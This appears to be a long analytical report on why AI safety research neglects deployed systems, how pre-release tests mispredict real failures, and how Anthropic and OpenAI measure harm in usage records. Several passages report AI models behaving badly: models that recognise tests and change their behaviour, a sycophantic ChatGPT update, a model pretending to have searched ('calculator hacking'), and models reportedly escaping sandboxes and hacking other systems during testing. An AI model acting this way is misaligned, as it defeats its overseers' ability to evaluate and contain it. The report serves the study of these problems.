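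Academics do not appear to lose citations by choosing high-risk topics, according to figures published by Strauss and colleagues. University papers in the eight high-risk areas average about 23 citations, compared with 22 for all the universities' papers on generative AI. Papers on behaviour average about 12, but there are only 16 of them. These figures are a weak test because they compare topics rather than methods. Even if a field study and a benchmark earned the same number of citations, a researcher who could finish three benchmarks in the time of one field study would earn more citations from the benchmarks.

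### The case for work before release

Strauss and colleagues also blame a focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They argue that alignment and evaluation research grew out of a philosophy, which they associate with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In this philosophy, the model itself is the source of danger because it might one day act autonomously. They say this philosophy shaped research at the companies and later spread to universities, and that it prioritizes speculative disasters over existing harms.

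People who hold this view could accept much of that description and still think their priorities are right. Learning from use works when the first failure is small enough to survive and the company can correct it. An airline that gives a customer the wrong fare rules can refund her and update the page. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped its developer's control, researchers might learn the cause from the usage records, but they could not undo the harm. A developer can decline to release a dangerous model, but once it has published the trained network, nobody can recall every copy.

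The argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely. If research before release could halve a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people, it would save 50,000 lives on average, more than most studies of existing products could save. Strauss and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's Wager, in which a small chance of an infinite gain or loss outweighs everything else. But the stakes here are finite, and engineers routinely design nuclear power stations against accidents far less likely than one in 1,000. The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the real probability. If it were one in a billion, the same research would save 0.05 lives on average.

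Timing is another reason research might turn away from deployed systems. Anthropic expects far more dramatic progress over the next two years than in the previous five, which would leave little time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in 2026, Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The first serious harm may also occur before any customer uses the model. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's most powerful models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked other organisations' systems. This happened in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability, so customers' usage records would have come too late.

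Another argument is that researchers could leave everyday faults to companies, which already have reasons to fix them because customers complain about wrong answers and lawyers sue over injuries. A catastrophe that has not happened yet produces no complaints, so research on it is more likely to go undone. But this argument applies only to faults that customers notice and dislike. Many users liked the sycophantic answers, and a person who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

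The argument for catastrophe prevention is sound for irreversible harms, but it does not justify leaving recoverable harms unstudied. Usage records are relevant to catastrophes too. Strauss and colleagues suggest that outsiders with access to these records could detect early signs of catastrophic jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). A limited release can also reveal a dangerous tendency in time to withdraw the model.

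### Has concern about catastrophe crowded out other work?

Even if the priority is right, it may not have caused the gap. Most of the companies' papers on generative AI are not about safety, so a focus on existential risk cannot explain most of the other 96%. Alignment research also has commercial value, so a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to do it. Strauss and colleagues themselves observe that it helped bring Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to prominence.

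Anthropic talks a great deal about catastrophic risks, but it also has a societal impacts team that studies how people use its models. This suggests that concern about catastrophe need not crowd out research on deployed systems. OpenAI, Meta and other large competitors had no direct equivalent of the team, according to a profile quoted in beSpacific's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure* reports that the team had nine of the company's more than 2,000 employees. In March 2026 Anthropic combined it with the economics team and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, and promised candid reports on what they learned. The Decoder puts the combined staff at around 30.

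Anthropic's publications are less lopsided than its staffing. Its *Societal Impacts* lists 51 posts from the alignment team and 35 from the interpretability team, compared with 26 on economics and 25 on societal impacts. A post about usage may not cover harm, so these numbers do not show that Anthropic studies harm after release as much as it studies alignment. But they suggest that a company can worry about catastrophe and still publish a fair amount about how people use its products.

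Teams concerned with long-term risks have themselves been unstable at OpenAI. The company disbanded its AGI Readiness team in 2024, according to Fortune, and moved the seven members of its mission alignment team elsewhere in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The head of safety systems left that summer, as did the head of ethics after less than a year in the job, according to Axios.

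OpenAI says its reorganisations bring safety closer to model development, and reorganising does not prove that a company does less safety work. Most of these changes also came after the period covered by the paper count. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the company sets its priorities according to existential risk. Commercial pressure seems to have disrupted work on both kinds of harm.

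### Monitoring without publishing

Some of the missing research may exist inside companies as charts and bug reports. A company that finds a fault through its logs can fix it the same week, while writing a paper takes staff time and may help competitors. Strauss and colleagues write that companies seldom share their telemetry with outsiders.

But internal work may not fill the gap. NIST participants thought practitioners should consider more carefully what telemetry reveals about usage, and said many organisations do not check whether people use fine-tuned models in ways that break the terms of service. Developers also see less of how their models are used in other companies' products. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations covered people who used its app but not business customers who used the API.

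Internal research does not always change a product. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance before the sycophantic update, but it admitted that this work had not become part of its deployment process. When a company fixes a problem without publishing what it found, a small firm that builds a homework app on the same model may have to rediscover it.

### Testing the explanations against each other

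Profit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because university researchers have no product to protect yet do not publish far more about deployed AI than companies do. Deployed AI is the subject of 6% of university research and 4% of company research, and in five of the eight risk areas combined, the university share is slightly lower than the companies'. Missing data and academic rewards explain this better, since both would hold back university research whatever the companies' motives.

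Companies have much of the data and do not depend on academic promotions, so cost, secrecy or different priorities must account for more of their own low share. The two percentages may be similar by coincidence, because companies are unwilling to publish what they know and universities are unable to find it out. Universities are not fully independent of the companies, since researchers move constantly between the two. Both percentages count topics, so they do not show how many papers drew on evidence from real use.

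Missing data and academic rewards are especially hard to separate as explanations, because either would lead researchers to produce many benchmarks and few field studies. Companies could reveal which matters more by opening their records. Studies of real use should follow fairly quickly if missing data was the main obstacle, but if academic rewards matter more, many researchers would probably turn the records into more benchmarks.

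## What do tests before release miss?

Tests before release often fail to predict what happens afterwards, which makes the shortage of field studies more serious. Developers test on unusual prompts, in short sessions and without the rest of the product. People also change how they use a system, and some models can detect when they are being tested. OpenAI has made its tests more like real use by replaying real conversations through new models, but its forecasts are still sometimes badly wrong.

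### Hard prompts and ordinary ones

Developers fill safety tests with difficult prompts because a good model would pass almost any test made of ordinary requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a test built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly. OpenAI cautions that the test's error rates do not represent average traffic.

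A model's failure rate in tests can be very different from its rate in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's tests with what its models did in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the hard test prompts about harassment, but only about 0.063% of real replies had the same fault, a rate about 330 times lower.

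A test that exaggerates the rate could still be useful if its results rose and fell with the real rate from one model to the next. The hard prompts did this only some of the time:

| New model | Type of failure | Real failures per 100,000 replies, old model to new | Failures on hard prompts, old model to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0% to 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 to 19.7 | 1.8% to 4.1% |
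| GPT-5.2 | Hate | 38.0 to 17.8 | 15.9% to 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 to 88.7 | 6.6% to 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hate | 17.8 to 39.0 | 2.1% to 5.7% |

In 13 comparisons the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the hard prompts correctly showed the direction of the change in seven of them, about as often as chance would. Three of the six misses were ties, because no model failed on any of the extremism prompts. Hard prompts are still the better way to find out how a model responds to a rare and dangerous request, which is the main reason developers use them.

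### One session, many weeks

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every evening for two months and gradually stops seeing his friends. Each reply might be sympathetic and reasonable, so a tester who read any one of them would find nothing wrong.

Companies do test some longer conversations. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations that suggest harmful intent only when read as a whole. But prepared conversations cannot show whether a person would become dependent on the system, because no real user takes part in them.

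A trial with volunteers could show this, but the results might come too late. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one every ten weeks on average, so an eight-week trial would take up most of the time between two updates.

### The model and the product around it

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, that testing a model by itself cannot show how the products built on it will behave. They imagine two medical tools that run on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone cannot distinguish the two tools.

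The researchers express the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding (the prompt, memory, document search, interface and tools) and C is the context (who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision). If S and C can vary, M alone does not determine B. They conclude that a claim about alignment should be made at the same level as its evidence, whether that is the model, single responses, whole interactions or the deployed system.

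A released product can be safer or more dangerous than the model that was tested. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on Astra without the filters and other safeguards used in ChatGPT, so the product may do better than the tested model. But OpenAI has also seen cases in which stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models four kinds of instructions and collected 180 transcripts. Two outside coders, who didn't know which instructions the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the model's answer. Instructions to help users check answers raised the average for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o at 0.33. The sample is small and the score doesn't measure harm, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a safeguard will work equally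 well after a company changes the underlying model.

The researchers also audited 16 public benchmarks against eight properties of interactions. None of the 16 measured whether the model helps users check its answers. Even the benchmark WildBench, which drew on more than a million real chat logs, still scored only single responses. The audit does not cover the private tests that companies run before release, and the researchers accept that a different list of properties would have produced different results.

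One objection is that companies don't need benchmarks because they already measure their deployed systems directly, through telemetry and A/B tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, response times, retention and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not whether users can verify an answer or how much of the work of correcting mistakes is left to them. They agree with a stronger version of the objection, that the field should standardise what practitioners already do.

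This is a fair answer about clicks and retention, but telemetry can include more. OpenAI also uses software to look for unsafe replies in real conversations, which is how Williams and colleagues measured failure rates in real use. The formula proves that a test of the model cannot guarantee how the system will behave, but it does not prove that the prediction will usually be wrong. Finding that out requires comparing predictions with real use.

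### Use changes after the test

OpenAI said in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that it had seen less of this a year earlier. A set of test prompts that represented ordinary use in early 2024 would have contained too few of these conversations to represent use in 2025. People may also give a more capable model harder or riskier work, and nobody can sample that work until people have the model.

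The system also changes after release, because companies edit its instructions and train later versions on users' reactions. Williams and colleagues tracked failure rates over time and found that the rate in a typical category varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. They caution that updates to the system prompt complicate the comparison. Even so, a failure rate measured in launch week may be out of date a month later.

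### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Its reasoning cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

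Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this had already influenced the results of alignment tests by March 2026. The effect may be growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice's results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on a single task.

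Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of whether six models respect warnings. The researchers compared a test with similar real tasks from the anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning referred to being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

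The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, ignoring the warning presumably looked like the right answer. The test cases only approximately matched real tasks, but the study gives reason to doubt that models always show their best behaviour in tests.

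Developers therefore need to measure how much, and in which direction, awareness of being tested changes each model's behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a score for how often the model's awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. The score was high in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Outside testers have the same difficulty. According to the news outlet Transformer, Astra mentioned tests in its reasoning much more often than its predecessor did, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of the model less useful.

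### What a clean result proves

Even a realistic test that the model did not recognise could be too small to detect rare failures. Suppose a model gets through 10,000 independent test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. The tester can therefore rule out higher rates at 95% confidence, but cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

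If a test of n conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies this rule to 100,000 conversations, in which a failure with a true rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A tester would need about 3 million conversations without a failure to lower that upper limit to one in a million.

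The limit applies to real use only if the test conversations are like a random sample of real ones. Suppose 1% of real conversations are long exchanges with someone in distress, the model fails in 5% of these, and the test includes none. The tester could run a million conversations and see no failures, but the model would fail in 5 of every 10,000 real conversations, or 500,000 in a billion.

The test conversations must also be independent. A tester who rewords 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 conversations, but if the model responds the same way to every version of a prompt, they count as only 100 tests and the limit is about 3 in 100. The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit for 10,000 independent conversations doubles to 6 in 10,000.

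### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's launch tests for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o missed the model's flattery of users because they had not checked for it, not because it was rare. Users noticed it within days. OpenAI withdrew the update and published two accounts of the problem, a short one that week and a longer one on 2 May.

The update included a new training score based on users' ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

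According to OpenAI, its prepared evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Expert staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some disliked the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk internally for some time. OpenAI later described its decision to trust the A/B test over their doubts as "the wrong call".

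After the rollout finished on a Friday, staff watched early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring after release quickly caught a fault that many people could see in a single conversation.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to offer optional early trials of some updates, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and provide notes on each update's known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change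 to be subtle.

The AI Disclosures Project blames commercial pressure for the release, while Nathan Lambert considers it an honest technical mistake. He argues that OpenAI has a culture of putting useful answers first, even if it earns less than it could from advertising.

Both readings fit the known facts. A company might train on its users' approval and trust an A/B test that showed approval because it wanted to keep its customers, or because it sincerely believed that satisfied users were well served. OpenAI withdrew a version that its test users had liked, which is evidence against the view that it simply wanted to maximise use, although public complaints gave it another reason to do so. OpenAI didn't mention a deadline or a competitor in either of its accounts, but a company would be unlikely to volunteer that information.

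OpenAI admitted that it had no "deployment evaluations" for sycophancy, which in context means the checks it runs before a launch. Its staff were monitoring the update from the first weekend. The AI Disclosures Project misreads the admission to mean that OpenAI thought monitoring after release was unnecessary, and part of the argument about commercial pressure rests on this misreading.

Which reading is right matters most for choosing a remedy. If the cause was technical, better tests might be enough. But OpenAI released the update despite a warning from its experts, so the power to stop a launch matters as much as the quality of the tests.

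### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real use. OpenAI's main method, which it calls deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of failure. OpenAI uses the share of replies that fail to forecast how often the new model will fail after release. It then runs the same checks on real conversations after release to see how accurate the forecast was.

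In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It almost removed the problem of models recognising tests, as GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, against 5.4% of the real ones. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or about 7. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparisons, while the hard prompts did so in seven.

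The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied in quality:

| Type of failure | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

*Failures per 100,000 replies.*

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The simulation did better with GPT-5.1, the model in which this fault first appeared. OpenAI later applied the method to that model and found the fault, so it could have known about it before release.

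For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also no more accurate on average than simply assuming that the new model would fail exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that it would be more accurate, but it was better in only 11 of 20 categories. It was better in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which OpenAI emphasises in its summary, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. The team also revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before anyone had looked at the real rates.

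The error on emotional reliance is especially relevant to slow harms. The simulation generates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a person and a model influence each other over several weeks. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and their early experiments with several replies did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. The cause of this error may therefore have been technical. Even so, the forecast was below the old model's rate, while the real rate rose to more than twice the old model's.

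The method leaves out much of what people do with OpenAI's models. The ChatGPT sample excludes business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Without API traffic, the sample cannot show how a homework app that another firm builds on the models will behave. OpenAI also says that the method can't measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Such a failure could still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

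Tools create a further difficulty, because replaying a request to delete a file could delete a real one. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses. In an experiment with its employees' programming tasks, a third model tried to tell the imitation from the real record. At first it mistook the imitation for the real record only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model could consult the original record, the code and examples of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since replayed more than 54,000 internal tasks with Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

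Developers can also turn individual failures into tests. After a model that worked alone on long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents. It reports that progress on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, but nobody could write the tests until the first incidents had happened.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely connected with tools and long tasks than for other failures. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled contain at most two user messages, so the collection is also poorly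 suited to finding harm that builds up slowly.

OpenAI staff produced all these error rates, and outsiders cannot recalculate them without the private conversations. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a planned six-week review. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

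## What have companies found in their own records?

Companies can look for harm in real conversations as well as in tests. Since December 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have published estimates of how often Anthropic's chatbot Claude encourages false beliefs, how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis, and how much people leave to AI agents. These estimates weaken the claim that companies ignore what happens after release. But AI models labelled most of the data, and outsiders cannot check the labels.

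### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic's staff could never read more than a tiny share of the conversations people have with Claude, and many of these conversations are private. With Anthropic Insights, Claude does the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how this works:

1. Software draws a sample of conversations. The sample is usually random, but staff can narrow it to one subject, as they did with US politics before the 2024 elections.
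2. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software answers the simplest questions, such as how many messages the conversation contains.
3. Software groups similar answers. It turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the answers into as many groups as the staff choose, sometimes thousands.
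4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, and Claude removes any group whose description still reveals private information.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with conversations from WildChat. One user wanted a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Claude summarised the request, the software grouped it with similar ones, and Claude titled the group "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". An analyst would see the group's title, description and size, but not the conversation.

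Some questions have a fixed set of answers, such as none, mild, moderate or severe. The software can count these answers without grouping them.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that having a model read 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 in fees at 2024 prices. Fees at that rate are unlikely to stop a large developer from using the method, though participants in the NIST workshops thought that cost kept some organisations from monitoring their systems.

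The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare events. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on the tool's privacy, gives 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. In a sample of a million conversations, a pattern that occurs less than once in 20,000 would be too small to form its own group. Such a pattern could occur almost 5,000 times a day in a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Anthropic merges some small groups, so the pattern might still appear under a broader title, but an analyst could easily overlook it.

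Anthropic's safety staff use the tool without the minimum size, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case they found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were automated and worked together, so Anthropic banned them. The tool also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's safety filters, which flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

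### How often it is wrong

To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Anthropic Insights matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It matched 84% in a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write realistic harmful conversations. Real conversations are probably messier than the ones Claude wrote, so both figures may be too high.

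The researchers also checked real data by hand. Claude's summaries were accurate for 96% of 200 conversations, and about 3% of the conversations in an average group did not clearly belong there. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out part of a long conversation that covered several subjects. Claude typically kept the more harmful requests, but it could still miss a worrying remark in the middle of a long homework session.

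These figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, because the 2024 paper did not test such questions. Most questions about harm are of these two kinds, so a study of harm needs its own accuracy checks.

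The wording of a question can lead Claude to report harm that didn't happen. If a researcher asks Claude what it did wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in every one, however well it behaved. Anthropic gives the example of asking about users' attitudes to running, where Claude might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, since reading is a stationary activity. Anthropic advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable", or to filter the conversations first.

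Group descriptions can also overstate harm. Claude is instructed to favour descriptions that state harmful behaviour clearly, which helps staff find real problems. But it may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Titles also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a group, so a typical conversation may be much milder.

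The group sizes are also unreliable. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation can belong to only one group, although about 10% cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends using questions with fixed answers to estimate how common something is, and using the groups to understand what it looks like.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that labelling errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Its own researchers work around this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks.

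### What people leave to agents

Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 users of Claude Code, its programming tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. It wanted to know whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more relevant to risk. The company defined an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. It analysed Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its API. The API sample covers other firms' products, which Anthropic leaves out of its studies of ordinary conversations.

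Half of Claude Code's turns (the periods in which it works before stopping) lasted less than about 45 seconds. One turn in 1,000 lasted more than roughly 25 minutes in late September 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users gave Claude different work.

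Experienced users let Claude Code act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic thinks these users had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary, but accepts that they may have given Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

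In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or almost 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls using the text around each one. When staff checked its classifications by hand, they found that it had sometimes recorded a person's involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high.

Anthropic often cannot tell what effect a tool call had. If the invented airline assistant cancelled a booking, Anthropic would see the instruction but might not know whether an employee had to confirm it. It could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. It believes that many apparent thefts of data were security tests. It also cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session. The study gives a good idea of what agents attempt and how people supervise them, but a much poorer idea of how often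 they cause damage.

### Conversations that could mislead people

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had analysed over a million conversations to learn how people ask Claude for guidance and when the model becomes sycophantic, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Insights Reveal 1M Chat Trends* (2026). The company reportedly used the results to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's most direct study of harm, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), had appeared three months earlier. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest might wrongly come to believe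 that the land is scrub, adopt the chatbot's view that jobs matter more than trees, or let the chatbot write a public comment that does not express their position.

The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation for each kind of distortion, on a scale from none to severe.

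The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes both confirming a delusion and giving the user fabricated information, so the figure is not an estimate of delusions alone. Severe distortion of value judgements and severe distortion of actions were rarer, each occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

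Moderate cases were much more common. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up around 40% of use, which lowered the overall rate. A product that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher rate than Claude.

The group descriptions illustrate what the ratings mean. Claude sometimes endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". It wrote complete romantic messages for some users and told them how long to wait before sending them. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

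The researchers also looked for signs that the potential for disempowerment had become real, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because a person may never notice the problem or return to the chat to mention it. But the classifier's false alarms would raise the figures, so the true rates could also be lower.

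The accuracy checks leave room for error in both directions. The first filter missed slightly more than 10% of conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any measure. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a conversation that a person called moderate and Opus called severe would pass this test. The test is therefore weak evidence that 0.076% is the right figure for severe cases.

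Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations on which users had sent feedback. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Users had also liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and a company that trains on short-term approval could make this kind of harm more common. The share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise over the year to late 2025, particularly after May. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but different people may also have started to send feedback, so the researchers do not attribute the rise to the new models.

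### Signs of a crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives comparable estimates for ChatGPT, both as shares of weekly users and as shares of messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

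For suicide, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people are counted in more than one row.

These numbers describe the state of the users, not harm that ChatGPT did to them. Some people would have been suicidal without a chatbot, and ChatGPT may have directed some of them to help. A company could therefore greatly reduce harm without changing the 0.15% figure.

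### From a percentage to a number of people

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to a figure cited by Sharma and colleagues. If 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be 1.2 million people a week. But a classifier that looks for something rare can flag more people wrongly than correctly.

Suppose p is the true share of users who show such signs, s is the share of those users whom the classifier detects, and f is the share of all other users whom it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then:

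sp + f(1 − p)

If the classifier flagged 0.15% of users and OpenAI made no correction for errors, the true share would be (0.0015 − f) / (s − f). Small changes in f make a large difference, as these invented error rates show:

| Affected users it detects (s) | Other users it flags (f) | True share (p) | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.28% | 2.2 million |
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.175% | 1.4 million |
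| 80% | 0.10% | 0.063% | 500,000 |
| 80% | 0.15% | 0% | 0 |

The classifier flags 1.2 million people in every row. In the third row, it wrongly flags only about 0.1% of the people who show no signs, but they make up about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. It would be hard to keep the error rate that low over a whole week. If the classifier judged each message separately and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, a person who sent 100 messages a week would still have about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged that week.

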